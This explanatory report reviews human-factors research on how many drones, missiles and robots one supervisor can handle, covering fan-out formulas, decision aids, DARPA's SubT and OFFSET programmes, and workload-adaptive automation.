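In the harder session, the drones of people with scheduling advice waited unnoticed for significantly longer than those of the management-by-exception group, and also spent significantly longer in queues. Cummings and Mitchell had expected people with this advice to leave few problems unnoticed, because the work would keep them involved with the drones.

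The advice drew operators' attention to problems that had not happened yet. An operator could ask for a later deadline to avoid a busy period, but each request took five seconds to answer, during which the operator could not make another. Requests almost always succeeded if made 15 minutes ahead and always failed if made at the last moment. Moving one deadline also tended to change the drone's arrival times at later targets, so solving one conflict could create another.

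Mitchell and colleagues saw people keep trying to get a particular delay until they succeeded, while other drones needed help. These people were trying to perfect the schedule for all four drones when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. Many people in this group and the plain timeline group rarely looked at the map. Some flew drones straight through dangerous areas, or tried to fire at a target because the timeline showed it was due, though the drone was circling over a different one.

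People with the plain table did better than expected. They had to compare the times in the table with the clock on the map screen, so they kept looking at both. They asked for delays only when they were about to miss a deadline. Overall, they performed about as well as people with the plain timeline, although they reported a high workload even in the easier session.

The four groups' scores did not differ significantly in the session with seven events. A test under light workload alone would not have revealed the main drawback of the advice.

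### Management by exception

Under management by exception, an agent acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action in time. Patriot's automatic mode worked the same way, though its crews sometimes had only seconds to object. In the drone experiment, this arrangement let the computer carry out the plan without people having to arm and fire, but they still had to notice when the plan was out of date. The group that used it had the best scores and the shortest waits, but Cummings and Mitchell found that including wait time still reduced the group's predicted capacity by 36 per cent.

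A veto also depends on noticing that something is wrong. Operators sometimes received a message, with a sound, that a target was no longer to be attacked. Across all four groups, they wrongly destroyed one such target in the easier session and seven in the harder one. The table and management-by-exception groups made more of these errors than the other two, but the numbers were too small to show a reliable difference. Operators using management by exception could make this error by doing nothing, whereas those with the table had to give the command to fire.

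Mitchell and colleagues thought that operators in the management-by-exception group had become complacent about firing, which the operators treated as the computer's job, while still taking responsibility for the routes. This group correctly cancelled 13 attacks. They used the veto button for five of these and removed the target from the drone's plan for the other eight, which took more steps. Observers' ratings suggested that these operators understood the current situation better than the other groups did, but were no better at anticipating what would happen next. They had more time to look at the map but were less involved in carrying out the plan.

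Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues, also with four drones, in which giving people less time to veto the computer's proposals increased workload and reduced performance. Participants often carried out the proposal themselves before the time ran out, which defeats much of the purpose of automating it.

### How far to trust the corrected formula

Only three people used each kind of help, so one unusually good or confused operator could strongly affect a group's average. Unnoticed waiting did not differ significantly overall between the four groups, so the ranking of the displays is tentative. The effect of workload is better supported, because all 12 people completed both sessions and unnoticed waits were significantly longer in the harder one. None of the 12 was an expert, and Mitchell and colleagues expected more training to reduce unnoticed waits,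 though they thought these would remain the largest part of the total. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission.

The formula counts waiting as if it took up the operator's time. In the invented example, an operator with 5.5 robots would spend only half the time interacting with them. That may be a reasonable allowance for human limits, but it does not show when the operator would run out of time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

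A further difficulty is that drones wait longer when there are more of them, whereas the formula uses a single figure for waiting. Suppose that neglect time still averages 540 seconds and interaction time 60 seconds, but both vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). Suppose also that the operator notices every problem at once and handles one drone at a time. Standard queueing theory then gives these average waits, and the corrected formula turns each into a different fan-out:

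| Drones supervised | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 seconds | 7.6 |
| 7 | 58 seconds | 5.6 |
| 10 | 121 seconds | 4.0 |

Every row assumes the same operator and type of drone. Waits measured with four drones give an estimated limit of seven drones per operator, but waits measured with seven give a limit below six. The estimated limit matches the number of drones in use at about six. Cummings and Mitchell measured waits only with four drones, so their percentages may not apply to larger teams. Real operators may also notice fewer problems as the number of drones grows, which would lower the limit further. Waymo's remote assistants face queues on the scale of a whole robotaxi fleet.

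The experiment also could not separately measure how long people took to recall what a drone was doing when they returned to it. This recall is part of interaction time, but cursor tracking showed only which drone a person had selected, not when they had understood its situation. Such delays after interruptions also matter for Navy operators redirecting missiles in flight.

### Simulating the whole team

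Later researchers replaced the single formula with simulations of the operator and vehicles. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that average neglect and interaction times leave out too much. Their model uses records of real sessions to estimate how a vehicle's condition changes while the operator is helping it and while they are not, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one they choose. A computer then simulates the mission thousands of times.

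To test the model, 64 people directed simulated vehicles in a search of a building. They had eight minutes to collect as many objects as possible and get every vehicle out, and each lost vehicle reduced their total by one object. Each person did this with teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles. People collected more objects as the team grew to six, but not significantly more with eight. They also tended to lose more vehicles in larger teams.

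The researchers built the model from the sessions of people who had the least automated help. It reproduced the number of objects those people collected almost exactly, and slightly overestimated how many vehicles they lost in teams of six and eight. This was an easy test, because the model was built from the same data. In a project report with the same title, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall and Cummings (2008) say that the model also made reasonably good predictions for people with better interfaces and vehicles that were more autonomous.

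In the group with the least help, scores were highest with four to six vehicles. People with eight could have left two outside, but most sent too many into the building and had to rush them out in the last minute. An organisation therefore can't rely on supervisors to recognise when they have too many agents, even when they are free to use fewer.

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) then used the model to calculate which vehicle the operator should help first in each minute of the mission. The model predicted that following these priorities would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

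Twelve new participants then managed eight robots in three modes. In the manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In the guided mode, the screen highlighted recommended robots, but they could choose any robot. In the automatic mode, they pressed a "Next" button and the computer chose the robot.

The automatic mode did not produce the predicted improvement, and scores did not differ significantly between the three modes. When the computer chose the robot, people took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction than in the manual mode, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had not selected. The researchers had assumed in their model that changing the order of the work would not change how long it took. A computer upgrade had also made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search task from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original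 predictions wrong. The predictions fell within the experiment's margin of error only after the researchers entered the new times.

Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide an operator's attention rather than dictate it. Operators scored no better with guidance than in the other modes, so the argument rests more on how easily the model went wrong and on what people preferred than on the scores. Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided mode best, and eight liked the automatic mode least, although it reduced their reported workload. Several said the highlighting had alerted them to robots they would otherwise have missed.

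That kind of help addresses the waits that went unnoticed in the four-drone experiment. Both systems offered optional advice, but one encouraged people to rearrange a schedule far in advance, while the other pointed out a robot to deal with immediately. Advice seems more likely to help when it shows supervisors which agent needs attention but lets them ignore the suggestion.

Workload also changes during a mission, which a single fan-out figure does not reflect. An operator may have plenty of spare time on average and still be overwhelmed for several minutes. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out into a model that predicts supervision failures in real time. A system could use such a prediction to delay new work or call a second supervisor before the first falls behind.

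### Pilots and delivery drones

Delivery companies can give each pilot more drones than the MIT operators had because the work is more routine and the pilots don't control weapons. Wing's 2025 waiver allowed up to 50 drones per pilot, though each pilot may have supervised fewer. The Flytrex pilot in Dallas supervised up to ten in 2026.

The corrected formula gives a rough idea of how long each drone would have to fly between problems for one pilot to supervise this many. If a drone with a problem waits one minute for the pilot and then needs one minute of attention, the average would have to be 18 minutes for ten drones and 98 minutes for 50. Highly automated drones may fly that long without a problem in good conditions, and alerts should reduce the time that problems go unnoticed.

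These averages do not allow for bad weather, which can affect all the drones at once. If 50 drones each needed one minute of the pilot's attention in a sudden storm, one at a time, the last would wait 49 minutes. A pilot can safely supervise that many only if the drones can land or return to base without waiting for help.

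## Navy operators redirecting missiles in flight

Operators in the four-drone experiment had to deal with faults, forgotten commands and new targets all at once. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can change target after launch, lets researchers study how operators handle new targets largely separately from the other two problems. The missiles fly themselves, and the operator's main job is to redirect some of them when the battle changes.

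### From fire-and-forget to redirection

A Tomahawk can hit a target over 1,000 miles away to within metres, according to Cummings (2004) in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. Operators could not redirect earlier versions after launch, but they can send the Tactical Tomahawk new coordinates in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, add that the Navy wanted missiles that could loiter, circling until someone gave them a target. A loitering missile could attack an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until its crew starts transmitting.

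Redirecting missiles in flight required a new system of human control, according to *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*. The designers had no experienced operators to observe, so they had to analyse the redirection decision themselves and test people in simulations. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in a single strike. The United States still uses Tomahawks heavily and fired at least 850 in just over a month of its 2026 war on Iran, according to Military Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (2026).

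### Choosing which missile to divert

If an enemy launcher appears while 16 missiles are in the air, the operator first has to find the missiles with the right warhead and enough fuel to reach it. Each has its own deadline, because it keeps flying and will eventually be unable to turn back in time. A missile that is not loitering already has a target, which the operator must abandon or give to another missile. The operator weighs these losses, picks a missile, sends the order and checks that the right missile received it. A superior may shorten the process by naming the missile to use.

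Cummings and Guerlain put the necessary information in a table called the decision matrix, with a row for each missile and a column for each target. An empty cell meant the missile could not reach that target. Otherwise, the cell showed how long the operator had left to divert the missile there. In one example, three of the four missiles could reach the new target, and the operator had ten, nine and six minutes left to divert them. The table also showed which targets were short of missiles.

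The number of possibilities grows faster than the number of missiles. If every missile could reach every target, an operator with eight missiles could divert any one of them and send any of the other seven to cover the abandoned target, making 56 combinations. Twelve missiles allow 132 combinations, and 16 allow 240. Fuel and warhead limits rule out many of these, and software can check those limits much faster than a person can.

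Choosing between the remaining missiles is harder to automate because the operator may have information that the software lacks. For example, an intelligence agency may expect another target to appear soon, or one missile may have an unreliable communications link.

To find out whether the software should recommend a missile anyway, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed version of the table. Each student made one decision with the computer's ranking of the candidates marked on the page and one without it. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because the computer could not take one piece of intelligence into account.

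The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They made more errors when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, which is consistent with automation bias. Some of these errors may have occurred simply because the intelligence made the problem harder. For their full simulation, Cummings and Guerlain chose the cautious design, in which the software found the candidate missiles but did not recommend one.

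### How many missiles one person can redirect

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a test of 42 US Navy personnel on this simulation. One screen showed a map of the missiles and targets with a time bar, and the other showed the decision matrix and a chat window. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) gives results for 13 or 14 people for each number of missiles, with new targets arriving every four minutes at the slower pace and every two at the faster.

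At both paces, people with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. The decline therefore began between 12 and 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain compare this decline with studies of air traffic controllers, who performed worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The missile results also supported the 70 per cent limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell used for drones.

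Fan-out is a poor guide to this limit, because a missile can fly its whole route without help. The operator's work came from new targets, which arrived at the same pace regardless of the number of missiles. Extra missiles mainly gave the operator more candidates to compare and more old targets to consider in each decision. Monitoring the health of agents is simpler. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the health of up to 15 drones, but the researchers studied mission control separately because health monitoring is only part of the work.

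The limit on how many missiles one person can handle is not firmly established. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 university students at the same three missile counts, with and without the matrix. They confirmed that the matrix was useful but could not reproduce earlier estimates of the limit. Students may respond differently from Navy personnel, and both experiments were small.

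The evidence on situation awareness is also inconsistent. In her 2004 account of experiments with 42 Navy personnel, Cummings reported no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. She suspected that the questions she used to measure it were not sensitive enough, or that asking them had made some people lose track of the missiles.

### Chat messages and the cost of switching tasks

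Operators had to answer questions sent through the chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time, or which missile could reach a particular target soonest. The researchers measured awareness by the accuracy of the answers and spare capacity by their speed. Chat seemed a natural way to ask, since Navy ships relied on it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Cummings found that many operators answered every chat question before dealing with an urgent new target, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them that redirecting missiles came first and chat mattered least. She classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the notice of a new target. These people tended to score lower on the speed and accuracy of their decisions (a correlation of −0.292, p = 0.008). The link remained significant when she controlled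 for the experiment's other main variables.

Cummings called this analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design. A correlation of this size accounts for less than 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring method, because the score included decision time and anyone who answered a chat message first decided later. People who found the missile task difficult may also have turned to the easier chat questions, so poor performance could have led to more chatting as well as resulted from it.

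The statistical evidence is also probably weaker than it looks. The p-value corresponds to about 82 results, which suggests that Cummings counted each person's results at the two paces separately. With 42 independent results, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The finding is a good reason to test whether messages distract supervisors, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm they do.

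Other research supports the idea that interruptions hurt performance. A supervisor has to concentrate on one task, which makes people less sensitive to outside events, while also watching for alerts, which makes them easier to distract. Cummings cites experiments by Gopher and colleagues in which people responded more slowly and less accurately when they switched between tasks. Performance also suffered when people only reconsidered whether to switch, so a message can slow down an operator who decides to ignore it.

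People may also forget where they were in a task after an interruption. In 1987, air traffic control contacted a Northwest crew with an updated clearance while they were working through a checklist. The crew forgot to finish the checklist and tried to take off with the wrong flap setting. The aircraft crashed, killing 154 passengers and crew.

Interruptions do the least harm between tasks, so a chat system could hold back less urgent messages until the operator is only monitoring. However, software cannot easily detect when someone is thinking, and a message that seems irrelevant may matter later. Cummings gives the example of two ships discussing a minor weapons fault on one of them. A filter might hide this conversation from a third ship's controller, who would need to know about the fault if their own systems failed and they had to hand over control of their weapons.

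Designers can also help people catch up after an interruption. Cummings and colleagues cite work by St. John and colleagues on a table that listed what had changed while the operator was away. The table appeared to work better than a video replay, probably because people could read it without watching everything they had missed.

### Why changing goals is hard

A supervisor who changes a goal has to know what each agent is doing, what it could do instead and how soon it must start. They also have to foresee side effects. The best missile for a new target may be the only one that can still reach its old target. Even if another missile can take over the old target, moving it may leave its own target uncovered.

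The supervisor must then express the goal in a form the machine accepts, such as coordinates for a missile or numerical priorities for a planning program. People often think in other terms. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) cites work by Hanson and colleagues in which operators planning drone routes thought more about overall aims than about numerical optimisation. AI agents accept instructions in ordinary language, though these can be ambiguous.

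Finally, the supervisor has to check that the machine has adopted the goal they intended. Cummings and colleagues describe the crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew were late and had accepted an unfamiliar route. The captain typed the first letter of the next waypoint into the flight computer and selected the first option it offered, which was the wrong waypoint, 132 miles away. The aircraft began a wide turn to the east. The crew realised something was wrong but didn't know what, and turned back towards Cali by hand. By then they were so far off course that they hit a mountain, and only four people survived.

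The flight computer was working properly and followed the captain's instruction, so a check for faults would have found nothing. The crew needed to see clearly where the new instruction would take them before they accepted it. The Patriot director whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 also needed to see clearly what that order would do.

### Stating goals at different levels

One remedy is to let supervisors state goals at whatever level of detail suits the situation. An operator could order missile 7 to attack a launcher, or ask the system to destroy the launcher by 12:30 using whichever missile is least needed for other targets. They could also ask it to suppress enemy air defences until friendly aircraft have left. Broader instructions are quicker to give, but the software must then choose which of the original targets to abandon.

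Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed dividing work into small tasks, each with its own level of automation, so that a supervisor could delegate some and keep control of others. Miller and colleagues developed a system called Playbook, named after team sports, where a coach calls a rehearsed play and the players work out the details. It grouped common tasks for unmanned vehicles into plays, each with a template for the operator. A supervisor might choose a play for searching an area, mark the area on a map and leave the software to select vehicles and routes.

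A play makes a goal easier to express, because its name stands for a procedure the designers have already defined, and it leaves the operator with fewer separate commands to give. But an operator can choose the wrong play as easily as the captain near Cali chose the wrong waypoint, so the system should show the resulting plan before any vehicle acts on it.

Clare and colleagues acknowledge that Playbook worked in experiments but argue that a fixed set of plays may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. They did not test this in their own experiment, which did not include Playbook. The objection is strongest when plays are the only commands available. If a play would divert a missile that the operator wants to hold for a target expected later, the operator needs a way to exclude that missile or choose another. This lets operators use what they know, but it also brings back some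 of the work the play was meant to save.

### Adjusting a planner's priorities

Clare and colleagues tried letting operators change how an automated planner scores plans. Such a planner scores each possible plan with a formula, called an objective function, and proposes the plan with the highest score. Designers usually fix the formula in advance, so the planner may keep following the old priorities after the mission has changed.

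Their planner considered five quantities: the area covered, the search tasks the operator assigned, the targets tracked, the hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency. Quantities the operator selected as priorities had a weight of 1. Unselected quantities had a weight of 0.05, except for hostile targets destroyed, which had a weight of 0.

For a simplified example with only two of these quantities, suppose that plan A scores 0.8 for area covered and 0.2 for tracking, while plan B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The planner multiplies each figure by its weight and adds the results:

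| Priority selected | Plan A | Plan B | Plan proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 0.81 | 0.45 | A |
| Tracking | 0.24 | 0.92 | B |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.30 | B |

The operator can redirect the whole team with one change, without giving orders to each vehicle. The planner calculates the side effects of that change, but only for the quantities in its formula.

In the experiment, 30 people each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. They had to find, identify and track ten hidden targets, and approve any attack. Ten people had a planner with fixed priorities, ten could select one priority at a time and ten could select any combination. All could compare the current plan with the proposed one and see what would happen if they added a task.

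Each person completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes. The changing instructions began with a search for new targets and a ban on attacks, and ended with an order to destroy all hostile targets.

Adjustable priorities did not significantly improve overall performance. However, people who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one priority. They were also better than the fixed-priority group at correcting the identities of targets when new intelligence arrived. They rated their own performance and confidence highest and were not significantly busier than the other groups.

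People limited to one priority at a time found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the main goal. They had more difficulty balancing several goals, and changed the planner's priorities about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for people who could combine priorities. Three of the ten people in this group also destroyed a hostile target when the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. If those three had been spread among the 30 participants by chance, all three would have been in this group only about 3 per cent of the time.

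Clare and colleagues suspected that the frequent changes had increased the risk of error, but could not rule out inexperience or poor training. The operators made these mistakes even though they had to approve every attack. A better safeguard might have been to enter the ban into the system, so that the software blocked attacks until the instructions changed.

Adjusting the priorities did not always help people understand the planner. One person who could combine priorities complained of having "to trick it into doing things". *Decision Support System Engineering for Time Critical Targeting* describes a related problem with military decision aids. As the aids analysed more of the battle, their results moved further from what users intuitively expected.

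Operators may also use adjustable priorities to pursue aims that nobody gave them. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several drones. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the mission time. By those two measures, participants made the best plans when they could not change the planner's priorities. Yet they gave the highest rating to the version that offered the most control, and explained afterwards that they had considered other factors and decided for themselves how much risk to accept. Their judgement may have been sensible, but an organisation that lets supervisors change priorities has to tell them which trade-offs they can make.

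## One supervisor with a team of real robots

The drones and missiles in the earlier experiments were simulated, so they failed only in ways the experimenters had planned. Real robots also fall over, lose radio contact and fail to start because of a loose cable. Two programmes run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which both held their final events in 2021, put one person in charge of many such robots.

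### Launching robots underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for hidden objects. Only one person on each team could direct the robots or see their data, though a pit crew could prepare the hardware. Each team had 30 minutes to set up and then 30 to 60 minutes to explore.

Team CoSTAR, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several universities, usually sent in four to six ground robots, some wheeled and some four-legged. In an earlier round, the Urban Circuit, a pit crew member had worked through paper checklists and told the supervisor what to do next. DARPA then cut the pit crew from nine people to four. Lifting a robot took at least two of them, so the team wanted software to take over the checklists. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting assistant,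 Copilot.

The first version planned and scheduled the tasks, but the supervisor still had to start most of them, do parts of them by hand and confirm whether they had worked. The supervisor had less to remember but also had to operate the new system. This arrangement did not scale, because every robot added its own tasks to the same person's list. A mission with four robots involved about 60 tasks before and during launch, and the screen showed only the next four. The supervisor also had to postpone some tasks and do others out of order, because with real hardware tasks took different amounts of time than in simulation, cables came loose and sensors did not power up.

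*NeBula* (2021), the team's main account of its system, explains that Copilot treated the supervisor as another member of the robot team and scheduled everyone's tasks together. The supervisor was the bottleneck, because each new robot brought its own computer but the team still had only one person to confirm the robots' tasks.

The team therefore automated more of the work. The new Copilot generated the task list for whichever robots the supervisor selected and revised the plan about every 1.5 seconds. It checked that conditions were right before each task and that the task had worked afterwards. If a task failed, Copilot retried it several times and allowed more time before reporting the failure to the supervisor, who could investigate or order another retry. People still had to press the power button on each robot, choose which robots to launch and give the final go-ahead before a robot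 entered the course.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured launch times from screen recordings and computer logs. In the Urban Circuit, without Copilot, the team needed more than five and a half minutes per robot on average. In the first preliminary run of the final event, it launched six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. At the old rate, that would have taken at least 33 minutes, longer than the 30-minute run itself. In the next two runs, each of the first three robots took less than a minute to launch.

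Copilot was probably not the only cause of the improvement. The team had also redesigned the supervisor's screen, improved the robots and gained more practice, and the comparison covers only a few runs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure the supervisor's workload.

The new screen cut the time needed to review a possible find from about 90 seconds to about 15. The team then had the software report less certain finds too, so the supervisor checked nearly six times as many in the same total time. In field tests, the team ran up to 11 vehicles at once, but it settled on six for the competition, mainly because radio bandwidth was limited. Using fewer robots also reduced the supervisor's work.

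### Recovering one robot

*An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robots in the 2021 system tried to solve their own problems underground before notifying the supervisor. Each robot compared its commanded speed with its measured speed. If the gap stayed large, the robot was probably stuck. It reset its route planner, in case the problem was only in the software, and then tried set movements such as wiggling. A four-legged robot that had fallen tried several times to sit up and then stand. If these attempts failed, the robot notified the supervisor and waited.

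When a robot had a problem, the supervisor had to work out where it was, what had happened and what it had already tried. On CoSTAR's screen, a robot's status flashed red if it had fallen, had a low battery or needed help, and one click centred the map on it. The status drew on more than 30 readings per robot, most of which the screen hid or combined to save space. In the final run, the supervisor went back to an older program to see the robots' maps of nearby hazards, which the new screen did not show. A summary can show which robot needs help, but the supervisor often needs details that it leaves out to repair the robot.

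Next, the supervisor acted, for example by steering the robot by hand or restarting its software. They then had to check the result, because a robot that is standing again may still be facing the slope it fell down. They could safely return the robot to automatic exploration and zoom back out to the rest of the team only after this check. The other robots had carried on, so the supervisor also had to catch up on what they had done.

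All of this required a radio link. The robots dropped radio relays as they went and were programmed to come back into range to exchange information, but a robot that fell while out of range could not send a request for help. Replacing a robot can be quicker than recovering it. In the final run, the team sent in two backup robots to make up for failures.

Handing control back is harder when robots are working on the same task. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had three robots build a square frame from four beams. One robot inserted the beams, another held the corner joints still and the third carried the cameras. They split most tasks into doing the work and monitoring it, and a person could take over either part. If a person steered the robot that held the joints, the camera robot kept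 monitoring. Once it detected that the joint was secure, the other robots continued automatically. This worked only if the person did the expected task and nothing else, because the robots lost their coordination if the person did extra work or undid an earlier step.

### When a robot should ask for help

A robot that asks too early wastes the supervisor's time, and one that asks too late wastes its own. Sellner and colleagues had the software compare how long the task would probably take if the robot made the next attempt with how long it would take if the person did. The expected time for the robot is:

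E = p × S + (1 − p) × (F + R)

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, S is the time a successful attempt takes, F is the time lost in a failed attempt, and R is the expected time to finish the task after that failure. The software estimated these values from earlier attempts and made the same calculation for the person.

Suppose a robot has an 80 per cent chance of inserting a beam in 60 seconds, a failed attempt takes 100 seconds, and a person could always do the job in 120 seconds. If the person takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (100 + 120) = 92 seconds, which is less than 120, so the robot should try first. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 30 per cent, the expected time with another attempt is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (100 + 120) = 172 seconds, which is more than 120, so the robot should ask for help.

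Whether a robot should ask for help or try again also depends on whether the person is busy. If the person needs 90 seconds to finish with another robot, getting help would take 210 seconds in total, so the robot should try again while it waits. The Carnegie Mellon software did not account for this delay and could ask one person for help with several tasks at once. Sellner and colleagues suggested adding the person's queue of work to the calculation.

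They tested the system on two members of their own project, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. Working alone, the robots completed a side of the square in 75 per cent of attempts. People who controlled everything by hand succeeded in 96 per cent, but took an average of 729 to 911 seconds, compared with 437 to 492 seconds when the robots did some or all of the work themselves. When the two project members could help only if the robots asked, one of them had no more success than the robots alone. Robots can usefully ask for help only with failures they can recognise. The other member found the workload heavy, probably because a skilled person received so many requests.

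In a second experiment, Sellner and colleagues studied how quickly people could regain awareness of a robot they had been ignoring. Thirty-two people played a video game between trials. When a robot needed help, they saw either a still picture or a replay of the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and had to identify which of seven errors had occurred. They were fastest with a 5 or 10 second replay, even though they could not answer until the replay ended. Longer replays and extra camera views tended to make answers more accurate but slower.

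Every request therefore took at least several seconds before any repair began. A supervisor underground would probably need longer, because the participants had already seen an example of each possible error. A wrong diagnosis could also waste far more time than a longer replay would take.

When several robots need help, software can suggest which one to choose. In *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), software learned from an operator's choices with a few robots, then predicted which robot that person would choose from a larger group if they could assess them all. In a study of 12 people, this helped with a simulated navigation task. This approach may suit operators better than a computer's own ranking, but it would also copy any bad habits they had with the smaller group.

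### Commanding a swarm

DARPA's other programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), gave one commander far more robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one of its teams during the final exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). Small drones and ground robots searched the town for information about a target, then had to find and secure it. Printed tags represented clues, enemies and explosives, and some could disable a robot by radio until a simulated medic revived it.

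The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Most missions began with a prepared plan, which the commander launched in stages. The commander then gave orders, such as to survey a building. The software could choose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. In an Oregon State University announcement, Adams compared this to a quarterback selecting plays, which is much the same idea as Playbook.

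Ordering 20 robots to survey a building takes little more effort than ordering two. The commander's routine work therefore depends mostly on the number of groups and orders, whereas fan-out is based on a person tending each robot separately. Faults in individual robots still increase with the number of robots. If each of 100 robots needed two minutes of personal attention every five hours, the commander would spend 40 minutes of every hour on recovery.

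Adams and colleagues estimated workload during 12 shifts. The commanders wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, and the researchers recorded speech and background noise. Every five seconds, software converted these measurements into a workload score from 0 to 100. The researchers counted 60 or above as overload and 25 or below as underload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

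The average score was about 47. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent; the paper gives 3.2) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. The commanders' own ratings were usually lower than the estimates. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

This conclusion needs several qualifications. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and relayed instructions. In the shift that Adams and colleagues describe in most detail, the commander had 91 real and 30 simulated vehicles available and deployed 103 of them over two hours, but they were not all active at once.

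The workload scores are uncertain too. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. They also filled in some of the speech data and most of the noise data. On the last day, one commander had nothing to do while waiting for a colleague to launch the plan, yet scored about 35, which counted as normal. The absence of underload in the results may therefore be due more to the scoring than to the job.

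An average also does not show the difficult periods. On a day when visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Technical faults were harder on the commander than the size of the swarm. The longest continuous overload, just over four minutes, came the day after the visit, when the radio network had failed and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the team restarted its systems. About half an hour later, with the system working, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks and stayed mostly in the normal range.

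### Faults inside a group

Commanders struggled most when they could not rely on group orders. In some shifts, the software assigned real and simulated robots to the same task, so a commander had to select the simulated drones one by one. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. One commander said this kind of work left no attention for anything else and described feeling "red lined".

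Group orders can also make it hard to tell what has happened to each robot. Drones flew back to the launch area both when they finished a task and when an enemy tag disabled them. On the visitors' day, the commander reached their highest workload score while trying to work out which returning drones had finished, which had been disabled, and what had happened to others that were blocked near the launch area. Later in the shift, the commander spent more than three and a half minutes in overload while counting how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries.

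The commander may also see the fault late. In strong wind the following day, drones of one model began falling from the sky just after launch. The commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions, and the order to bring that model back went out only when the data returned, about six minutes after launch. Another time, the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and a commander recalled "flying blind".

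A swarm can tolerate some of these losses. The OFFSET robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and many could do the same job, so the commander could often send another. CoSTAR had six robots, so each failure removed a sixth of its team. A group display is safest when robots are cheap and interchangeable, but even then it should show which members have stopped contributing and why. Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload but not how many faults they missed, so a comfortable workload score does not show that they detected faults well.

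### Automation that adapts to workload

If sensors can estimate a supervisor's workload, software could take over tasks when the supervisor has too many and return them later. Kaufmann and colleagues hoped to add such estimates to Copilot's planning. Heard, Fortune and Adams had already tested the idea in a laboratory with 18 people (*SAHRTA*, 2020). The participants did tracking, gauge and fuel tasks like those in the earlier complacency experiments, but also had to answer radio calls and walk between four screens.

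The software automated the tasks the person was not doing at that moment if three workload estimates in a row showed overload or if it predicted poor performance. It returned the tasks when workload was low or the prediction improved. Another version left the tasks with the person but changed how the person interacted with them. For example, it could switch an alert from sound to a visual signal, or let the person answer a radio call by voice instead of using the controls.

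During the busiest periods, people without the adaptive software scored 0.56 out of 1 for overall performance. The average was 0.77 when the software automated tasks, 0.72 when it changed the alerts and controls, and 0.66 when it did both. These figures are only suggestive, because just eight people used the adaptive versions and the score left out automated tasks, so the groups were not always doing the same work. The software also counted any spoken radio reply as correct, which made answering by voice look more effective than it might be in practice.

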